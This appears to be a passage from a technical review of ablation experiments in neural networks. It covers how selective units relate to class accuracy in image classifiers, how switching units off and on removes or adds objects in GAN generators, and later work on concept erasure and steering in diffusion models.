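The overall results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues, who also found that removing selective units from their CIFAR-10 network did less harm than removing other units. For the worst-affected class, however, removing selective units does more harm, and Zhou and colleagues base their defence of selective units on this result.

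Unlike the overall accuracy drop, however, the max class accuracy drop depends on how the losses are spread across classes. For example, removing either of two units could lower accuracy by 73 points summed over 365 classes. If removing the first lowers every class by 0.2 points and removing the second lowers a single class by 73, the overall drops are identical, but the second unit's max class accuracy drop is 365 times larger. The correlation with the worst-hit class therefore shows that removing selective units does concentrated damage, but not that it does more damage in total. By the overall measure, it did less.

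The L1-norm was the only property associated with more damage on both measures. This supports the assumption behind the DeepMind group's indirect check, which found no positive relationship between selectivity and L1-norm. Selectivity and L1-norm can still both predict class damage, since ablating a unit may cause damage because its weights are large or because it carries information about one class.

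The L1-norm result applies to whole units and does not carry over to single weights. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% whose removal did the most harm, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Some ways of disturbing the large weights as a group reduced accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for random weights. A unit's L1-norm adds up the sizes of many weights, so it can be a useful guide to importance even when the size of a single weight is not.

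Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. They trained five copies of the Places AlexNet from different random starting weights. They then fitted a logistic regression classifier on the fifth-layer units of three copies and tested it on those of the other two. The classifier predicted the most affected scene from a unit's full list of scores, such as its selectivity for each of the 365 scenes.

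The prediction was right for 38.67% of units with concept alignment scores, 38.28% with class correlation and 38.08% with class selectivity. Averaging the three sets of predictions gave 39.06%. Picking a scene at random would succeed about 0.3% of the time. That baseline is too low if certain scenes are often the worst hit, because always naming the most common one would beat 0.3%. Still, the relationship between a unit's responses and the damage from ablating it carried over to separately trained networks.

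Zhou and colleagues conclude that concept alignment outperformed the other two measures, but the differences are tiny. Two copies of a 256-unit layer have 512 units, so the scores correspond to 198, 196 and 195 correct predictions. The method also named the wrong class for about three units in five. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because chance partly determines which class is worst hit when several have similar losses.

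### Batch normalisation and dropout

Both groups found that training methods affect how much a network depends on single units. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of the Places AlexNet. Its overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit lowered accuracy less for the class it affected most. This fits the DeepMind finding that batch normalisation lowers class selectivity.

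In a separate network, Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to whole feature maps in the fifth layer, switching off half of them in each training batch. The max class accuracy drop shrank greatly for every unit in that layer, and far fewer units matched a visual concept. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, the drops grew. They interpret this as compensation, with class-specific information becoming more concentrated in the fourth layer.

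These comparisons are mild evidence against the suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that selective units may be harmful. If concentrating class information in single units reduced AlexNet's accuracy, spreading it across more units should have raised accuracy. Batch normalisation left accuracy about the same, and the network with extra dropout was 2% less accurate. The evidence is only mild because each method also changes training in other ways.

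### Twenty units for a ski resort

The MIT group returned to classifiers in 2020 to test whether a small set of units could account for a network's ability to recognise a scene. Bau and colleagues studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the 365 scene classes in the Places dataset. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer together matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

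One of these units responds to airplanes, although the training data had no airplane label. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has classes for airliners and warplanes. A simple cut-off on the unit's activity separated those two classes from all other objects with 85.6% accuracy when airplanes and non-airplanes were weighted equally.

For the ablations, the researchers measured how well the network could tell one scene from all the others, again giving that scene and the rest equal weight. Chance is 50%, which is also the score of a network that never answers "ski resort", because it is wrong about every ski resort and right about everything else. They ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one reduced ski resort accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out images, which avoids the selection problem in the greedy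 experiment.

| Units remaining in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 20 units, about 4% of the layer, almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. Removing the other 492 instead lowered the network's score on the same test by only 3.7 points, although it could then recognise hardly any other scene. The 20 units were therefore necessary for most of the ability and nearly sufficient for it, at least without retraining.

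Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the ski resort experiment for each of the 365 scenes. Removing the 20 most important units reduced two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. Removing the least important units could also improve accuracy on a class.

Most of the accuracy lost by removing the 20 units was in scenes other than ski resorts, though the average loss per scene was small. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which is about 255 points summed over 365 scenes. Even a complete loss of the ski resort class could account for at most 100 of these. The other 364 scenes must therefore have lost about 155 to 255 points in total, or roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points each on average.

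Bau and colleagues found further evidence in adversarial attacks, which make changes to an image that are too small to see but cause the network to misclassify it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activity of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised the activity of units for beds, people's heads and sofas, although none of these objects appeared where the units became active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class or the new one. We would expect some agreement, since an attack has to work through units that strongly affect those two classes, but the result shows that the ranking from ablation also applies when no units are removed.

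### Whether the important units are the selective ones

Bau and colleagues ranked units by the damage their removal caused. The ranking alone doesn't show that selective units are the important ones, because removing an unselective unit can also do great damage. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are clear visual concepts, but none is the class itself, and all appear in other scenes.

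To test the connection across the whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted the scenes for which each unit was among the four most important. With 365 scenes and 512 units, the average unit was in the top four for about three scenes. Units that were important for more scenes had a higher concept IoU, meaning they matched human concepts better than units that were important for only one scene or none.

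This links importance to interpretability, though not to class selectivity. The most easily named units seem to be useful because they detect things that many scenes share. Zhou and colleagues had offered the same explanation for why concept IoU predicted the worst class drop less well than class selectivity did: a unit aligned with a concept spreads its contribution over several classes. Looking only for units devoted to a single output class would miss some of the most informative ones.

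Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, ablated units and found that their selectivity for a class was only weakly related to their importance for it. The class most impaired by removing a unit was rarely the one for which the unit was most selective, so that class is an unreliable guide to the unit's function. These results are compatible with the correlations that Zhou and colleagues reported, because they compared a unit's highest selectivity for any class with its largest accuracy drop in any class. Both values can be high for the same unit even when the classes differ.

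The relationship may be weak partly because the class selectivity index ignores how strongly a unit responds, so a unit can score 1 even if its output is too weak to affect later layers. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined selectivity and activity together in four ImageNet classifiers. For each class, they divided every layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four equal groups by average activity. They ablated one of the resulting 16 groups at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

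Removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet, it did far more damage than removing neighbouring groups. Removing this group from the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, although "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer. Removing groups that were just as selective but less active did much less damage. Hayne and colleagues suggest that Zhou and colleagues found a weak relationship because considering selectivity alone mixes these strong and weak effects.

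The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where other groups also had large effects. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, each group contained 256 of a layer's 4,096 units, so the experiment shows the combined effect of many selective and active units, not the effect of any one.

Tests on other kinds of network have also found class-specific damage from switching off groups of selective units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 neurons in an audio model that were specific to both classical music and jazz, and this affected classification more than switching off randomly chosen neurons did. Switching off neurons specific to anger and happiness in recordings of emotional speech reduced accuracy for those two emotions and changed it little for the others.

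*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a similar result for units that respond to faces. The activity of these units predicted how much recognition suffered when researchers silenced them, with a correlation of −0.61. (The correlation is negative because losses of accuracy are recorded as negative numbers, as in the plots by Zhou and colleagues.) When they silenced only the top 1% of face-selective units in each layer, the correlation was −0.54. Silencing face units in only the first five layers strongly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to its response to other categories. Face-selective units in different layers therefore seem to work together, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to any single unit.

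### Overall accuracy or class accuracy

The reply from Zhou and colleagues works best for networks with many classes. With 365 or 1,000 classes, even the complete loss of one barely changes average accuracy. But two of the three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested had only ten classes. In those, a 23-point drop in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is far from negligible, but selective units still did not stand out as more important. Averaging over many classes may explain why selective units looked unimportant in ResNet-50, but it can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results.

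Overall accuracy doesn't show which classes an ablation affects, even when there are only ten. Removing one unit might lower accuracy by 20 points on a single class, and removing another might lower it by 2 points on each of the ten, but both would lower the average by 2 points. Meyes and colleagues studied a digit network with ten classes and found that some units mattered only to particular classes. The DeepMind group did not report accuracy for each class, so the selective units in its networks could have been no more important than other units overall and still have been important to a few classes each.

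Which measure is better depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants a smaller network with the same average performance needs the overall drop, and by that standard selectivity is a poor reason to keep a unit. Someone who wants to know how a network recognises bedrooms needs the drop for each class. The DeepMind warning that studying selective units "may be misleading" was about understanding networks, so the class-level evidence is more relevant to it. Anyone who looked at the images that activate the bed unit could have guessed which scenes the network would recognise less well without it. They would have been misled only if they had also assumed that the unit mattered to the network as a whole.

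A drop in class accuracy doesn't show what the network has lost. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, describes a VGG-16 unit that responds to people wearing hats. Removing it reduces accuracy on "baseball field" and "construction site", perhaps because the network no longer detects caps and helmets. Bau calls such evidence "circumstantial", since a classifier returns only class scores, which don't show what it detects. The group therefore turned to image generators, where the effect of removing a unit is visible in the picture.

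## Removing and adding objects by switching units in image generators

In *GAN Dissection* (2018; ICLR 2019), Bau and colleagues switched units off and on to find which ones a generator needs to produce a particular object.

### Why ablation is a different test in a generator

A bed in a classifier's input photograph activates the bed unit, but ablating that unit does not remove the bed from the photograph.

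Units in an image generator are active before the image exists. Bau and colleagues (2020) give the example of a unit in a generator of kitchen images that is active where lampshades will appear. Its activity is part of the computation that produces the lampshades, not a response to lampshades already in the image.

If a unit's activity correlates with an object in the generated picture, the object cannot have activated the unit, but something earlier in the generator may have caused both. For instance, an early layer might set up a living room, activating some units that produce the sofa and others that produce the rug in front of it. The rug units would be active whenever a sofa appeared, but switching them off would leave the sofa in place.

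If forcing a set of units on makes a door appear on a blank wall, those units are enough to produce a door in that setting. Ablation alone would show only that the generator depends on them to produce doors.

### Matching units to objects

The team studied Progressive GANs, generators whose training starts with small images and adds layers for larger ones. Each generator had been trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, living rooms or conference rooms. Most of the experiments used layer4, which has 512 units. Each unit's feature map has 8 × 8 positions, so each position corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel patch of the final 256 × 256 image.

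To match units to objects, the researchers ran a segmentation network on the generated images. It assigned pixels to 336 classes of object, 29 object parts and 25 materials. They then computed the IoU between each unit's active region and each concept, much as they had done for classifiers. This time, though, they chose a separate threshold t for each pair of unit and concept:

t = the value that maximises I / H

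Here, I is the mutual information between whether the unit's activity at a pixel exceeds t and whether that pixel belongs to the concept. H is the joint entropy of these two yes-or-no facts, the information in both together. The ratio is 1 if each fact determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit matched more than one pattern of pixels. In a living room generator, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

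### Measuring and maximising the causal effect

The next step is to force units off and on. Let U be a set of units and P a set of positions in their feature maps. The layer's activities then divide into r(U,P), which the experimenter controls, and r(rest), which stays as it was. With f as the part of the generator that turns the layer's feature maps into an image, there are three images to compare:

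original image: x = f(r(U,P), r(rest))

ablated image: xₐ = f(0, r(rest))

inserted image: xᵢ = f(k, r(rest))

The constant k holds one value for each unit, its mean activity at places where the object appears. The average causal effect of the units U on an object class c is the difference between the last two images:

δ(U→c) = E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)]

The function s equals 1 where the segmentation network finds class c and 0 elsewhere. E is the average over many random input vectors and positions. To compare rare objects with common ones, the researchers divide the result by the average of s in the unaltered images.

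For example, trees might cover 20% of the pixels in normal images, 8% when a set of units is off and 35% when it is on. The average causal effect is 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27, or 1.35 after dividing by 0.20. Adding trees contributes 0.15 to the difference and removing them contributes 0.12. A set of units could therefore score well because turning it on adds many trees, even if the generator can produce plenty of trees without it.

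Finding the best set by trial and error is impossible, since there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. The team instead gave each unit a weight α between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it:

partial ablation: (1 − α) × r

partial insertion: α × k + (1 − α) × r

If a unit has an activity of 4, a k of 10 and a weight of 0.25, partial ablation lowers its activity to 3 and partial insertion raises it to 5.5. Because small changes in the weights cause small changes in the image, a computer can improve the weights gradually. It looks for the weights that minimise

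−δ(α→c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect. In the second, ‖α‖₂ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. The penalty keeps weights low for units that contribute little. Bau and colleagues started with weights proportional to each unit's IoU with the object, adjusted them on random images and positions, and kept only the 20 largest. They fixed the number at 20 to compare objects and generators equally, not to estimate how many units an object needs.

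### Removing trees, windows and chairs

The clearest measurement of removal comes from the 2020 paper. Bau and colleagues skipped the optimisation, took the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, and ablated them in a generator of church scenes. Over 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The trees were fewer and smaller, while the buildings stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before.

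Where a tree had covered part of a building, the altered image showed plausible walls and windows. The researchers concluded that the generator seems to compute more of the scene than it displays, including details of the building behind the tree. Alternatively, the later layers might produce a wall wherever the tree's features are missing and the neighbouring positions contain a building, in which case the hidden wall would not have existed in any form until the ablation. The altered images alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but either would require the generator to represent more than a flat pattern of pixels.

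Other objects varied in how easily they could be removed. In a conference room generator, ablating 20 units chosen for their causal effect removed most of the pixels for people, curtains or windows across 1,000 images. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The type of scene also mattered. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

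Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. Nearly every conference room has chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the same number of units was ablated for each object. One living room generator had 65 units in layer4 that matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave 45. If essential objects have more units, they would survive the loss of 20 more easily. A fairer comparison would remove the same share of each object's units.

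### Adding doors

To add doors to church scenes, the team set 20 door units at a single position to their typical values for doors. On buildings, a door usually appeared, and its size, orientation, material and style varied to suit the wall. The change worked particularly well where there was already a window, and it enlarged existing doors. In the sky or on a tree, it had almost no visible effect.

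The 2020 experiment repeated this on 10,000 images, at every position in the feature map, and showed the same dependence on context. Each unit was set to the level it exceeds only 1% of the time, instead of its mean value for doors, so the result does not depend on one particular constant.

The door units are therefore sufficient to produce a door only in a suitable setting, and the rest of the layer helps determine the outcome. To see where the difference arises, Bau and colleagues tracked the change through the later layers. They divided the change in each feature map by that map's average magnitude to make layers comparable. The effect increased up to layer 12 and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers therefore amplify the same signal by different amounts depending on the surroundings. How they suppress a door in the sky remained unknown.

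The researchers also used this method to build a painting program. The user picks a concept such as "dome" or "tree" and brushes over part of the picture, and the program switches 20 units on or off there. In one example, a user replaced a church's steeple with a dome, and the generator supplied the details that joined it to the building.

### Units that cause visible flaws

Some generated images contain artifacts, such as distorted patches. To find the units responsible, the researchers looked at the ten images out of 1,000 that activated each unit most. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units in layer4 whose top images had obvious flaws. Ablating these units removed the artifacts and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

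They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for the realism of a set of generated images. To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through a classifier called Inception and record the activities in one of its late layers. They summarise each set of images by the mean μ of these activities and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. The distance is

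FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one activity, this reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0.

The team compared 50,000 real photographs with 10,000 generated images. It also asked online workers which looked more realistic, the altered image or the original:

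| Change to the generator | FID | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Bau and colleagues did not sample the 10,000 generated images at random but chose ones in which the artifact units were highly active, since these were most likely to have the flaws. The fall in FID was therefore measured on the generator's worst images, and the gain over all its output would probably be smaller. Selection can also raise the starting FID even when each image looks fine, because the selected images may be less varied than real photographs. The workers' preferences are useful here because they concern individual images.

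The random units are a somewhat weak comparison for a related reason. The researchers chose the images for high activity in the artifact units, so 20 random units would usually be less active in those images, and removing these units would change less. A stricter control would ablate 20 other units that are just as active in the same images. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk on the same work, gives different figures for this experiment. FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, a similar relative improvement of 39% instead of 37%.

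A second, automatic method partly confirmed the manual choice. For each unit, the researchers generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated it most and computed their FID. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had picked. Two random sets of 20 units out of 512 would share about one unit on average. Ablating the 20 worst-scoring units also reduced the artifacts.

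### How localised the objects are

The church experiment shows that information about trees is spread very unevenly across units. Removing the 20 tree units, about 4% of layer4, eliminated over half the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. This resembles the classifier result in which 20 units accounted for most of the ability to recognise ski resorts. The generator result is more specific, because researchers can check directly that other objects are still there.

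Bau and colleagues searched for sets of units because they found that an object tended to depend on several. Their experiment therefore does not show that an object depends on one unit. The 65 sofa units make up 13% of their layer, and 31 units in a dining room generator matched tables or parts of tables.

Bau and colleagues tested a window unit in the kitchen generator on 800 images with a window covering more than 5% of the picture and 800 without one. A cut-off on the unit's peak activity separated the two groups with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But large windows often appeared when the unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

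A generator may need several units to produce an object because the units duplicate one another or because each contributes something different. There is evidence for the second explanation. In the kitchen generator's layer5, 41 units matched parts of objects and 19 matched whole objects. The conference room generator had separate units for a person's head and body. If one unit produces the top of a chair and another produces the legs, removing either would leave a damaged chair, but this would not mean the units were redundant.

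In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) developed tools for artists who wanted to alter the output of StyleGAN2, a later generator. They report, without measuring it, that changing a single feature map usually has no meaningful effect because the network has so much redundancy. They therefore grouped the maps in each layer by how similar their spatial patterns were, and let the user ablate, rotate or enlarge a whole group at once. Their method needs no list of objects, but a group may not correspond to an object.

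### What the segmentation network can miss

All the pixel counts depend on the segmentation network, which makes many errors. The one Bau and colleagues used has a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These errors affect relative changes less than absolute counts. If the network always missed a third of tree pixels, the counts before and after ablation would both be too low, but the percentage drop would be correct.

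However, the segmentation network's errors could differ before and after ablation. If ablation leaves a blurred shape that a person would still call a tree, the network may stop labelling it, which would exaggerate the effect. The search for the best weights has a similar weakness, because it selects whatever changes the segmentation network's output. This is usually the object, but it could be some detail that the network mislabels as the object.

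Bau and colleagues tested the labels on 512 units of a living room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the people who described the unit's top images used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of those labels. Most of the five failures arose because people and the automatic method looked at different numbers of images. For example, people who saw 20 top images of one unit called it a sofa unit, but across 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings.

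The automatic method could not confidently label the other 47 units. One of them was consistently active on the white bands at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, a concept missing from the segmentation network's list.

Poor images cause the opposite problem, false matches. The segmentation network found "sky", "ground" and "building" in distorted pictures from an older bedroom generator. The team could remove many of these matches by leaving out units whose top images had an FID of 55 or more.

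### From GANs to diffusion models

Most image generators now in use are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and repeatedly runs the same network to remove some of it, usually following a text prompt, until a picture remains. Each unit therefore acts many times while the model creates one image. The prompt typically enters through cross-attention layers, where each position in the image draws information from the words.

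In these models, researchers can add, move and blend objects by intervening on internal activity, but switching off a few units removes objects less reliably than it did in the church and conference room generators.

In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) ran a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that was similar to the GAN experiments. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to look for the neurons in the cross-attention layers that most affected how well a picture matched a concept. Zeroing the 14 neurons they found for "Dog" did not stop the model from generating dogs. Zeroing the 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also damaged pictures of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic man.

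Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about dogs is spread across the network, and that the Van Gogh neurons also carry information about other things. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and the number of neurons selected depends on a cut-off. In another of their tests, raising the cut-off from 1 to 3 reduced the number from 34 to 7. Switching off more neurons might have removed the dogs, though perhaps with more damage elsewhere.

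*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) puts numbers on a similar difficulty. It compares zeroing the weights of selected neurons with retraining them to suppress a concept:

| Change to the model | Erasure score (higher is better) | Match to ordinary prompts (higher is better) | Success of attacks that restore the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
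| Selected neurons zeroed | 87.50 | 21.47 | 88.33% |
| Selected neurons retrained | 96.83 | 24.57 | 43.54% |
| Same number of random neurons retrained | 67.11 | 25.09 | 88.61% |

Choosing the right neurons clearly helps, since retraining random ones erased much less. Zeroing the selected neurons suppressed the concept for normal prompts, but it also made pictures for unrelated prompts worse, and specially designed prompts usually brought the concept back. The GAN experiments did not test for this kind of recovery, because their generators took random numbers as input and nobody searched for inputs that would restore the trees.

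Larger components can also have specific effects. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Cutting the link between one head and the words for an object reduced the share of objects with the right shape from 90% to 76%, while doing the same to other heads had little effect. The head was therefore important for producing the right shape, but not essential.

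*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests an intervention closer to the door experiment. For prompts where the model FLUX leaves out a requested object, the method shifts the activity of selected attention heads along a learned direction to make the object appear. Intervening on the lowest-ranked heads brought little or no improvement.

### Learned features instead of units

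In much recent work on diffusion models, researchers intervene on learned features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a fixed combination of units, so it counts as a single direction in the sense used here. Researchers can add a feature to part of an image or subtract it, just as Bau and colleagues switched units on and off.

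Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, compared such features with individual neurons in SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that needs only one to four steps. The team, which included Bau, described its interventions as similar to those of *GAN Dissection*. They ran the model twice from the same noise, changing one detail of the prompt, such as "pig" to "bunny". They then took the features or neurons that differed most between the two runs and moved them from one run into the other, only within the region of the object.

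The researchers judged each edit by how well the result matched the new prompt for a given amount of change to the picture. Learned features did better than neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit, including adding an object and changing one object into another. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture. Neurons still gave some control, producing a good range of edits.

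Changing learned features can also remove a concept from every picture. *SAeUron* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on activity from all the steps of Stable Diffusion, then changes only the features with the highest importance scores for the unwanted concept.

In a diffusion model, the timing of an intervention also matters. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. This worked in the early steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed in the middle and late ones, when the layout was already largely settled. In one case, the intervention turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the large book that filled most of the scene.

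Even in the early steps, Tinaz and colleagues needed strong interventions. They suspect that information bypassed the interventions through skip connections, which carry activity directly from early layers to late ones. *GAN Dissection* describes a generator in which everything that determines the picture passes through the chosen layer, so information can't bypass an intervention there. Ablating a unit in one layer of Stable Diffusion is therefore a weaker test of whether the model needs the information that the unit carries.

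In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) returned to individual channels, which correspond to units, in five recent models, including FLUX and Qwen-Image. They ranked the channels in each layer by the size of their mean activity. Zeroing the highest-ranked channels at every layer and step ruined the pictures, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked ones made little difference. The damage to the whole picture shows a general dependence on the highest-ranked channels, unlike the specific effect of the tree units.

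The same channels also carry information about particular subjects. When Turri and colleagues copied them from a picture made with one prompt into a picture made with another, the subject of the first appeared in the second. For most of the models, copying 1,024 channels in the middle layers worked best, far more than the 20 units that Bau and colleagues used to add a door. The copying worked well only when it was limited to the subject's region. In one version of FLUX, this limit raised a joint measure of similarity to both pictures from 3.0 to 20.1.

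## How layers, redundancy and replacement values change the result

The damage from ablating a unit depends on how researchers run the test as well as on the unit. Selective units can look unimportant when researchers rank all of a network's units together, but important when they rank the units within each layer. A unit may seem dispensable only because another unit carries the same information. Ablation can also make a unit seem vital only because the constant that replaced its output disrupted later layers.

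### Ranking units within each layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, re-examined the DeepMind result in fully connected networks. Their networks for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, had two hidden layers of 100 units. Their CIFAR-10 network had four hidden layers, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. Some versions used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and others sigmoid units, whose output lies between 0 and 1. The researchers trained with no regularisation, an L2 penalty on large weights, dropout, or dropout with batch normalisation. They trained each version 35 or 50 times from different starting weights and averaged the results.

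They reduced each unit's output T to two states, active or inactive, and computed three quantities from how often each state occurred with each class Y:

entropy: H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

mutual information: I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity: the largest value, over all classes y, of Σ P(t|y) log₂ [P(t|y) / P(t)]

Entropy is highest when a unit is active for half of the images, whatever their class. Mutual information is high when the unit's state helps predict the class, and KL selectivity is high when the unit behaves very differently for one class than for images in general. A unit that is active for only one of ten equally common classes has little mutual information (0.47 bits) but a KL selectivity of log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. A unit that is active for exactly five of the classes scores 1 bit on both.

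To test each measure, Amjad and colleagues ranked the units by it, ablated them cumulatively from each end of the ranking, and tracked the test error. If a measure reflects importance, removing low-ranked units should raise the error less than removing random ones, and removing high-ranked units should raise it more.

When they ranked both layers of the MNIST network together, their result agreed with that of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the units with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. The difference was slight in networks trained with the L2 penalty and large in those trained with dropout. KL selectivity was a slightly better guide to which units could be removed, but this advantage disappeared in some of the other networks.

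The low-ranked units were mostly in the first hidden layer, which explains the result. All three measures were higher in the second hidden layer than in the first. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit, so removing the lowest-ranked units first eliminated almost the whole first layer before any of the second. The second layer builds its class-specific features from the general ones in the first, and can't do so once these are gone.

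Within each layer, the pattern reversed. In ReLU networks without batch normalisation, removing units with low mutual information or low KL selectivity generally did less harm than removing random units, and removing those with high values did more. Exceptions included the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, where removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more harm than removing random ones.

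Part of this success was easy to achieve because only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network seemed to be active. Ablating those 70 disabled the network, while ablating the other 180 had a negligible effect. Any measure that gives inactive units a score of zero will do well in such a layer, even if it is a poor guide to which active units matter most.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox: a relationship that holds within every group changes direction when someone pools the groups. Suppose two layers have three units each:

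| Layer | Selectivity of the three units | Damage from ablating each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

Within each layer, ablating a more selective unit does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units the correlation is −0.54, because units in the second layer are more selective but ablating them does less damage.

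The DeepMind networks met both conditions needed for Simpson's paradox, since selectivity rose with depth and ablations did more damage in early layers. But if the paradox were the whole explanation, Morcos and colleagues should have found a positive relationship between selectivity and ablation damage within each layer. They found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones.

Batch normalisation may account for some of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found that their result became unclear when they combined it with dropout. Networks trained with both withstood random ablation better, and it made little difference whether high-ranked or low-ranked units were ablated first. Amjad and colleagues suggest that deeper layers had become more redundant. Sigmoid networks also gave inconclusive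 results. The fairest comparison would be with the DeepMind group's fully connected MNIST network, but the group plotted layer-by-layer results only for its two convolutional networks.

Batch normalisation can't be the full explanation, because Kanda and colleagues found that deleting the more selective units within a single layer of AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, tended to do less damage. The number of classes may matter, since a unit that serves one class affects a tenth of the images in a ten-class network but only a thousandth in AlexNet. The positive relationship is therefore well supported only for small, fully connected ReLU networks with few classes, although the advice to compare units within a layer applies more widely.

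Deeper layers can matter more than early ones. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters from each of the 16 convolutional layers of VGG-19. Removing 10% of a layer's filters did the most damage in two of the deeper layers. In another deep layer, raising the share from 10% to 25% made almost no difference. Some classes also depended on layers that mattered little to other classes.

### Duplicate units and joint codes

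Measures of single units can mislead even when the units compared are in the same layer. Amjad and colleagues describe two cases. In one, two units always have the same output. In the other, neither unit carries any information about the class by itself, but together they determine it.

Suppose a network uses two units, A and B, to tell cats from dogs, which are equally common. Each unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the network answers "cat" if A + B is greater than 0.5. If A is set to 0, the sum for a cat is still 1, so every answer is correct. If both are set to 0, the network always answers "dog" and is right half the time.

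In the exclusive-or case, an image shows a cat when exactly one of units A and B is active, and all four combinations of their outputs are equally common. Each unit is active for half of the cats and half of the dogs. If A is stuck at zero, the network outputs "cat" whenever B is active and is right half the time.

| Case | Class selectivity index of each unit | Accuracy without A | Accuracy without A and B |
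|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 50% | 50% |

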